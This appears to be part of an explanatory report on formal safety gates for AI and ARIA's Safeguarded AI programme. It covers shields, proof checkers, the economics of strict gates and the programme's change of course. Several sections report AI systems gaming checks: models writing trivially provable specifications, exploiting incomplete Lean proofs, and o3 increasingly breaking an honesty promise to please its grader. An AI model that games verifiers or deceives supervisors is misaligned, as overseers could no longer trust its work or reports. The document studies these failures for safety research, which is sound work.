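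The true dynamics may also change after training. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a shield that infers hidden properties of its surroundings as it runs and filters out actions whose outcome is too uncertain. The shield consistently reduced violations compared with other methods in simulations whose conditions differed from those in training. The paper also proves a limit on the average rate of violations that depends on errors in the learned model, provided that the harm has a certain mathematical structure, but a single run can still exceed that limit.

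A perfect safety record can also mean that the gate never let the proposer act. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tested a shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The shield kept the robot safe in every run, above the 90% that its theorem guaranteed, but it did so by replacing the agent's action with that of a simple backup controller at every step. The robot's score was exactly the maximum for staying upright, so it apparently balanced in place. The result is evidence about the backup controller and doesn't show how the agent would have acted if the shield had let it.

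### Learning from counterexamples

When a gate rejects a plan, it can also give the proposer a counterexample, a specific case in which the plan fails, such as "on a cloudless afternoon with low demand, the voltage at this substation reaches 1.06". The proposer revises the plan to handle that case, the verifier looks for another, and the process repeats until none is left. Developers can stop there or train the proposer on the record of failures and repairs, so that its first attempts improve.

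Researchers already use this approach for software. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) mentions recent systems that repair proofs in response to counterexamples. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, suggests rewarding a model for partial progress, such as leaving fewer conditions unproved or ruling out more possible counterexamples. A model learns very little from a pass-or-fail result when nearly all of its early attempts fail.

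However, every counterexample comes from the world model, so the proposer can learn from it only about dangers that the model includes. This could move harm towards the model's gaps. Suppose two local lines can each export 10 megawatts of solar power before their true voltage exceeds the limit of 1.05. The records for line A are right, but those for line B understate its impedance, so the model permits 17.5 megawatts there.

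| | Line A exports | Line A true voltage | Line B exports | Line B true voltage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 13 MW | 1.065 | 13 MW | 1.065 | Refused, with a counterexample for line A |
| Revised proposal | 10 MW | 1.050 | 16 MW | 1.080 | Accepted |

The proposer's target is to export 26 megawatts in total. In response to the counterexample, it cuts exports on line A and makes up the difference on line B, where no counterexample appears. Line A is now safe, but line B is in more danger than it was under the plan that the gate rejected. The proposer has no hidden aim and responded sensibly to accurate feedback.

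Researchers could test for this effect by planting a known error in a verifier's model, training a proposer on the resulting counterexamples, and measuring how much of its activity shifts to the faulty part. They would also need to compare it with a proposer that had no such training, because the gate might still have reduced the total harm. In the example, the combined excess voltage is the same before and after the revision, but all of it now falls on one line.

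### Can a model game a proof checker?

Developers increasingly train models on verdicts from automatic checkers, and models sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Dalrymple thinks proof checkers are much less vulnerable to this than tests, because a model has to prove its program correct in all cases, not just the tested ones (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof. ARIA hoped that AI companies would use its tools to train their next models.

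The argument is convincing for the most familiar way of gaming tests. If a grader runs a battery controller on ten recorded days, a model can get a perfect score with a controller that works only on those days. But the model can't prove that this controller works on every possible day, because that claim is false.

But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be weak, and models have exploited this in training. *Re:Form* trained a small model to write specifications for existing programs. The model earned one reward if the specification compiled and another if Dafny could prove that the program satisfied it. It learned to write weak specifications that were trivial to prove. *Re:Form* then added a reward based on the specification's logical strength. That seems to have made trivial specifications rare, though weak ones remained common.

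The thesis on automating formal verification lists the same problem among the main failures of such training. In each case the model wrote both the statement and the proof, so it could choose a statement that was easy to prove. A gate can prevent this if people fix the safety specification beforehand and the proposer supplies only the plan and the proof. The proposer can still look for plans that meet the specification in unintended ways.

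A proposer could also exploit the software around a kernel. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs in Lean, a widely used proof language. A server compiles each attempt, and the result determines its score. Lean lets mathematicians mark part of a proof as unfinished and compile the rest, so the server has to report these placeholders as well as errors. If the score depended on compilation alone, the system would be rewarded for incomplete proofs. The paper argues for auditing finished proofs at the kernel level instead of relying on the compiler's report.

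*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* notes that several recent training methods reward the verifier's verdict, and that a model can learn to obtain approval without proving its program correct. Its own method therefore includes a separate audit of the submitted program and proof, and a failed audit overrides the verifier's approval.

These accounts show what causes the problem much better than they show how often it occurs. No model in these cases got a false statement past a sound kernel, which supports Dalrymple's claim about kernels. The cases also support the suspicion that training on verdicts directs a model's effort towards whatever the kernel doesn't check, which is close to the kind of redirection that matters for a gate.

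### Do models learn to side with the grader?

A model can earn high rewards for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. A language model might similarly learn to do whatever its grader rewards instead of what its developers want. The two aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary training can't distinguish them.

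In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows what OpenAI's leadership wants or what its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. A model that cares about what the leadership wants should follow the leadership's preference in both cases. If it follows the grader's preference in both, they call it a reward-seeker.

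The documents have to present the two authorities as disagreeing, because in earlier trials that mentioned only one, models tended to assume that the others agreed with it. Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the company's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each time whom the model had been trained to please.

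They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
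|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was evidently capable of honesty, since it was mostly honest when it believed that honesty would earn a reward. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though more strongly in some sets than in others. The tendency to side with one non-grader over another, such as users over the law, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

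Training on automatic verdicts may not turn every model into a reward-seeker. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. However, this was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been less intensive than o3's.

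Neither study used a formal gate, but the o3 result bears more directly on redirection than a count of violations does, because it concerns what the proposer optimizes for. A reward-seeking proposer behind a sound gate would have to find real proofs, so its reward-seeking would not harm anything the specification protects. But if the specification doesn't mention the rural district that loses power every evening, such a proposer has no incentive to prevent those outages, even if it correctly predicts that the operator would object.

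Researchers could test this with the same method by teaching one copy of a scheduling model that the gate checks for unfair power cuts and another that it doesn't, then comparing their schedules. If only the copy that expects a check treats the district fairly, the proposer's good behaviour depends on the gate and won't extend to anything the specification doesn't cover.

### Why might reward-seeking spread?

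The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which habits reinforcement learning will make more common and which it will make rarer. It considers a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from those that score above average. Each batch strengthens a habit in proportion to both the share of attempts that show it and how far those attempts score above average. A habit found in 10% of attempts is therefore strengthened ten times as much as an equally high-scoring one found in 1%. The developers compared predictions made before reinforcement learning with the results of 318 training runs, and found that share and score advantage together predicted changes better than the initial share alone.

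Applied to a gate, the formula suggests that an exploit can't spread until the proposer happens to produce it. After that, each batch of training makes the exploit more common as long as it earns reward. The gate removes that reward only by rejecting the exploit, so training reinforces an exploit the gate misses as it would any useful skill.

Reward-seeking has an advantage in training because it works on almost any task. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets about 1,000 opportunities for reinforcement if there are 10 kinds of task, but only about 10 if there are 1,000 kinds. The general strategy of working out what the grader rewards gets 10,000 opportunities in both cases. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that enough task variety could make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it was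 at the start, although more variety was needed when it started out rarer.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread, and check it on real language models. They also predict that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that carry over between tasks, including reward-seeking. They predict only the direction of the pressure, so a particular model may not adopt these strategies, as the result for Olmo illustrates.

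The prediction implies a drawback to training proposers on a wide range of proof tasks. Variety should make a model better at finding proofs in unfamiliar areas, which a gate's operator needs. But it also rewards proving exactly what the specification demands and nothing more, because that works with every proof checker. This is enough for a theorem in pure mathematics, but a proposer choosing actions for a power grid would protect people only as far as the specification requires.

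## How much useful work can pass a strict gate, and what has ARIA's programme shown?

If a proposer protects people only as far as the specification requires, the operator can write a stricter specification and widen the credal set to allow for errors in the world model. Both changes close gaps but also make the gate reject plans that would have been safe and useful.

The two changes can differ greatly in cost. Take the energy reserve from earlier, which falls or rises by one unit each hour. Suppose the operator starts with 60 units, has to keep enough of them to limit the risk of ever running out, and can sell the rest:

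| Highest chance of a fall in the credal set | Permitted risk of running out | Units to keep | Units to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 10 | 50 |
| 40% | One in a million | 35 | 25 |
| 45% | 2% | 20 | 40 |
| 48% | 2% | 49 | 11 |
| 49% | 2% | 98 | None |

Cutting the permitted risk by a factor of 20,000 raises the required reserve by only 25 units, because the reserve grows with the logarithm of the strictness. Raising the highest chance of a fall from 40% to 49% adds 88 units, which is more than the operator has, so the gate rejects even a plan that sells nothing. In this example, at least, the operator can meet a very strict threshold if people know the system well, but not even a loose one if they don't.

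The operator also notices the cost of refused plans every day, but rarely sees an accident that the gate prevented. Suppose a strict gate adds £20,000 a day to the gas bill and removes a daily one-in-2,000 chance of an accident that would cost £100 million. The gate is worth having, since it prevents £50,000 of expected damage a day. But an operator who switches it off has an 83% chance of getting through the first year without an accident, and will have saved £7.3 million by then. Other operators may well wrongly conclude that the gate isn't worth the money.

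Users would then press for a looser gate, and their best argument would be to cite the refused plans that save the most money. If those plans save money by skipping precautions, they are also the most dangerous ones to let through. Users looking for savings could therefore widen the certified set in the direction the proposer was already searching, without the proposer having to argue for it.

### A provably safe robot factory

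*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), a sympathetic explanation of the original proposal, lists a "high alignment tax" among its weaknesses. The method would be so slow and expensive that the major AI companies might have to stop developing larger models for a year or more.

A reviewer of that post, who had also discussed the plan with davidad in person, thought it quite implausible that anyone could run a superhumanly efficient, AI-designed factory that makes robots and also prove it safe. The reviewer regarded such a factory as the minimum AI would have to provide to be useful, and had similar questions about household robots and software on personal computers.

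Parts of a factory are easy to verify. An engineer could prove that a robot arm stops whenever somebody opens its cage, using a model of the arm, its brakes and a sensor. To prove the whole factory safe, the engineer would also have to model suppliers' software, workers who tape over a faulty sensor, and whatever the factory's robots do after customers take them home. The operator could limit the specification to the cages, leaving most possible harms uncovered, or cover everything with a very wide credal set, in which case probably no production plan would pass the gate.

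Supporters of the gate reply that narrow, well-understood domains should come first. Dalrymple set seven criteria for the first applications in ARIA's programme:

- The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods.
- Scientists already understand it and can measure what matters, so the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts or the amount of computation.
- Small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the predictions.
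- A lack of reliability is keeping automation out.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Mastering the problem at large scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- An existing predictor or controller provides a comparison.

Grid balancing meets these criteria well, and a robot factory fails at least the second. But Dalrymple's list of areas to explore was broader than the criteria imply. It included robots in human environments and the spread of infectious diseases, both of which depend heavily on how people behave.

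Starting with narrow domains is sensible engineering. It can show that a gate lets some useful work through, but that only partly answers the reviewer, who doubted that a gate could let through enough.

### Would 5 per cent be enough?

According to Dalrymple's 2024 plan, countries or companies could rationally agree to use advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees if the restricted period lasted less than 15 years and gated AI yielded more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. By the end of that period, gated AI should have made society resilient enough against rogue AI for people to safely use the full potential of superhuman systems.

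The argument uses a simple game with two players, each of which chooses either gated or unconstrained AI. Gated AI yields a fraction *a* of the unconstrained value each year for T years, then the full value. If γ is the yearly discount factor, the share of the total value that remains is

α = a(1 − γ^T) + γ^T.

Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33% a year, the main US interest rate at the time, which gives these results:

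| Years of restriction (T) | Value in the meantime (a) | Share of total value kept (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 25% |
| 15 | 5% | 49% |
| 15 | 17% | 55% |
| 10 | 5% | 62% |
| 10 | 17% | 66% |
| 5 | 5% | 78% |

If one player breaks the agreement while the other keeps it, the first will almost certainly win the race to advanced AI but may cause a catastrophic accident. Dalrymple treats a 50% risk of an accident as the least confident assumption. If winning safely is worth 1 and an accident is worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth about 0.5. Keeping it is worth about α, provided that gated AI hardly ever causes accidents. Cooperation is the better choice when α exceeds roughly 50%, which is very close to the result for 15 years and 5%.

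On these assumptions, getting a gate sooner matters more than getting one that passes more useful work. Shortening the restriction from 15 years to 10 raises α by 13 percentage points, while more than tripling the yield, from 5% to 17%, raises it by only 6.

Even then, neither player wants to cooperate alone, because if the other is racing, racing too gives at least some chance of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for hares if they doubt one another. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would create the scientific consensus players need to trust the agreement.

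The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the players think unconstrained AI is. A government that puts the risk of an accident at 20% expects a payoff of about 0.8 from breaking the agreement, so even five years of restriction at a 5% yield isn't attractive. The 5% is an average over the whole economy. A grid operator might get most of the benefits of AI through a gate, while a robot manufacturer might get none and would have reason to lobby against it.

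### What ARIA planned to demonstrate

ARIA's programme was meant to replace such estimates with evidence. It began in mid-2024 with £59 million, and Dalrymple divided it into three technical areas, each aimed at a common objection:

- **Scaffolding** would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. Teams would build a language, a proof checker and tools with which experts who aren't mathematicians could write world models and specifications.
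- **Machine learning** would answer the claim that provably safe AI can't compete. A single organisation would train a controller for an important system, at least in simulation, with verified limits on its risk. The controller would have to perform better than uncertified ones and also cope better with adverse events.
- **Applications** would answer the claim that nobody would use such a system. At least one organisation would have to run it in production.

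The machine-learning area was the most direct test of the trade-off between strictness and usefulness. If a certified controller beat the uncertified ones, the gate would not have reduced that operator's performance. According to ARIA's funding page, this area was to receive £18 million, all of it for one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security.

Dalrymple wanted work in this area kept secret by default. A method for making AI certifiably obey any specification would also help people with harmful specifications, so success would reduce accidents but make misuse easier.

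### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase in November 2025, close to the application deadline. It had already funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months developing full proposals. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. This made a dedicated team seem much less valuable, since many of the abilities it was supposed to develop would probably soon appear in ordinary models. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team, and quickly agreed when its chief technology officer asked whether they could stop.

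ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, which would have funded gated AI for physical systems such as grids. ARIA let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few.

ARIA's programme page gives a different reason for this second decision. The applications were meant to show a way of offering AI to customers with far less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. That made sense only under the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA thinks progress has since falsified this hypothesis, which would mean that anyone can already use powerful AI without going through a gate.

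Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over from Dalrymple, who became technical advisor. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann says timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient through tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. Cybersecurity is the first application.

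ARIA stopped before anyone had trained the certified controller that was supposed to compete with uncertified ones. The programme therefore didn't establish whether strict gates make AI uncompetitive, and none of this is evidence that gates fail. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning phase is mildly encouraging, since he assumes that ordinary AI models will be good enough to write the world models and proofs a gate needs. But better proof-writing doesn't ensure that a world model is accurate, and stronger AI models would also be stronger at proposing actions for the gate to check.

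The change of course counts against the political argument for gates. In the two-player game, each player gives up unconstrained AI because the other does. If powerful AI is already on sale, an operator can compare a strict gate with a cheaper ungated product, which adds to the pressure to loosen the gate. The game was also about an agreement between rivals, which Ammann no longer relies on reaching in time.

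The gate itself is a later aim. As the tools mature, Ammann hopes to move into energy, transport and medical devices, where a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller would be certified as one system. One of the programme's open questions is whether AI models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Ammann assumes that people won't have to trust the AI blindly, but adds that how much it helps them still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof checker can't make an uncooperative AI look for a good proof or point out a hole in the specification.

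### What the application teams delivered

The best-documented application team is SAILS, which works on medicine supply chains. It is led by the CEO and CTO of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for gated AI. According to ARIA's programme page, it is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

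Another team, at Oxford, set out to give AI systems for business processes formal, quantitative guarantees. It planned to build probabilistic models of the processes and use PRISM, an established verification tool, to check automated systems against safety benchmarks (University of Oxford, 2025). The university's SAGEflex team worked on power systems, the main example here.

In 2024, Dalrymple set the standard of comparing a team's controller with existing operations, but ARIA's programme page gives no such results. In the first phase, teams worked part-time to find out what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's tools existed. The comparisons were supposed to come from later phases that ARIA cancelled. The SAILS interviews and models are useful groundwork, but an operator can't learn from them how many good plans a strict gate would reject.

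Much of the remaining work is mathematical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams working on subjects including category theory, probabilistic modelling and supermartingale certificates. Together they are to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and certificates. A large gate may require that definition, but a small one could use existing languages.

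### Where are the prototypes?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-wrote the 2023 explanation of davidad's plan, complained about this order of work in a later review. The 2023 roadmap called for early experiments within months. One was a toy version of *Super Mario* in which an agent would plan against the worst case in a set of possible worlds. The same method would then be applied to smart grids.

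About two years into the project, Segerie knew of no public version of the game. Segerie argued that somebody should have built it by then if it was simple, and that it would be useful to know if it was not. The lack of prototypes was Segerie's main reason for not recommending "safe by design" research more strongly to policymakers. The reviewer who raised the robot factory also wanted minimal prototypes that tested the most doubtful steps, because the reviewer expected them to fail and thought it better to find out early.

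The complaint is weaker now because researchers have since built small working gates, such as the battery gate and the learned shields described earlier. The shields that use a credal set come close to what the *Super Mario* experiment was meant to test.

These prototypes leave out the steps that critics doubt most. They ran in simulations, so nobody had to find out how a real battery or grid behaves. A fuller prototype would need a world model built by people and AI systems for a real operation, a specification agreed with the people affected, and a strong proposer with a commercial goal. ARIA's programme page describes tools, models and research projects, but no working gatekeeper of this kind, so Segerie's complaint still applies to the complete workflow.

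Such a prototype could be small. A team could take a year of records from one local grid, let a proposer write schedules for a gate with a narrow credal set, and repeat with wider ones. For each width, the team would report how much money the certified schedules saved compared with the control room, and how many would have broken a limit in a more detailed simulation that neither the gate nor the proposer had seen. An operator could then see how many more plans the gate refuses as each gap is closed.

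### Software first

ARIA is spending its application money on software instead. It opened the cybersecurity work with a call for proposals on 20 May 2026 and has since chosen eight projects to share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment project seems closest to the original gate, since it concerns limits on what an untrusted AI can do.

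The teams must build security-critical components that are good enough for everyday use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. They must also state which attacks the proofs cover and the assumptions the proofs rely on. They work in eight-week sprints, and a central red team attacks each verified system. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which presents ARIA's case for the call, asks whether the methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Year 2000 bug fix.

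Dalrymple favoured this area partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical industries, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. The other reason was that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send data that once travelled along dedicated wires, so attackers with capable AI can reach them. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for such connections. Verified software on the HACMS helicopter had already withstood attack, but the proofs took a lot of expert work.

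AI has since greatly reduced the effort this work takes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. Such verification used to take experts years and was impractical for most real projects. Dalrymple's prediction that ordinary models would soon acquire the necessary skills has held up well, at least for software.

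According to Ammann, formal methods can advance in scale, from toy examples to software in daily use, or in scope, from simple programs to systems that involve physical processes, chance and learned components. The 123 libraries are a large advance in scale. A robot factory needs an advance in scope, because its main difficulty is describing people and machines accurately enough, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve that.

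For software, faster proofs do ease the trade-off. A gate that accepts only verified programs rejects every program without a proof, including the good ones. When a proof took years, that excluded nearly all useful software. If the proposer can prove a library secure in a short time, the gate can accept much more without lowering its standard. As proofs become routine, Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people audit them.

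ARIA's red team could help show where those specifications and assumptions fail. Whenever it breaks a verified component, the builders can check whether the attack exploited a gap in the model or in the specification. They can then add the missing assumption or property before the next sprint and count how many useful programs fail the stricter standard.
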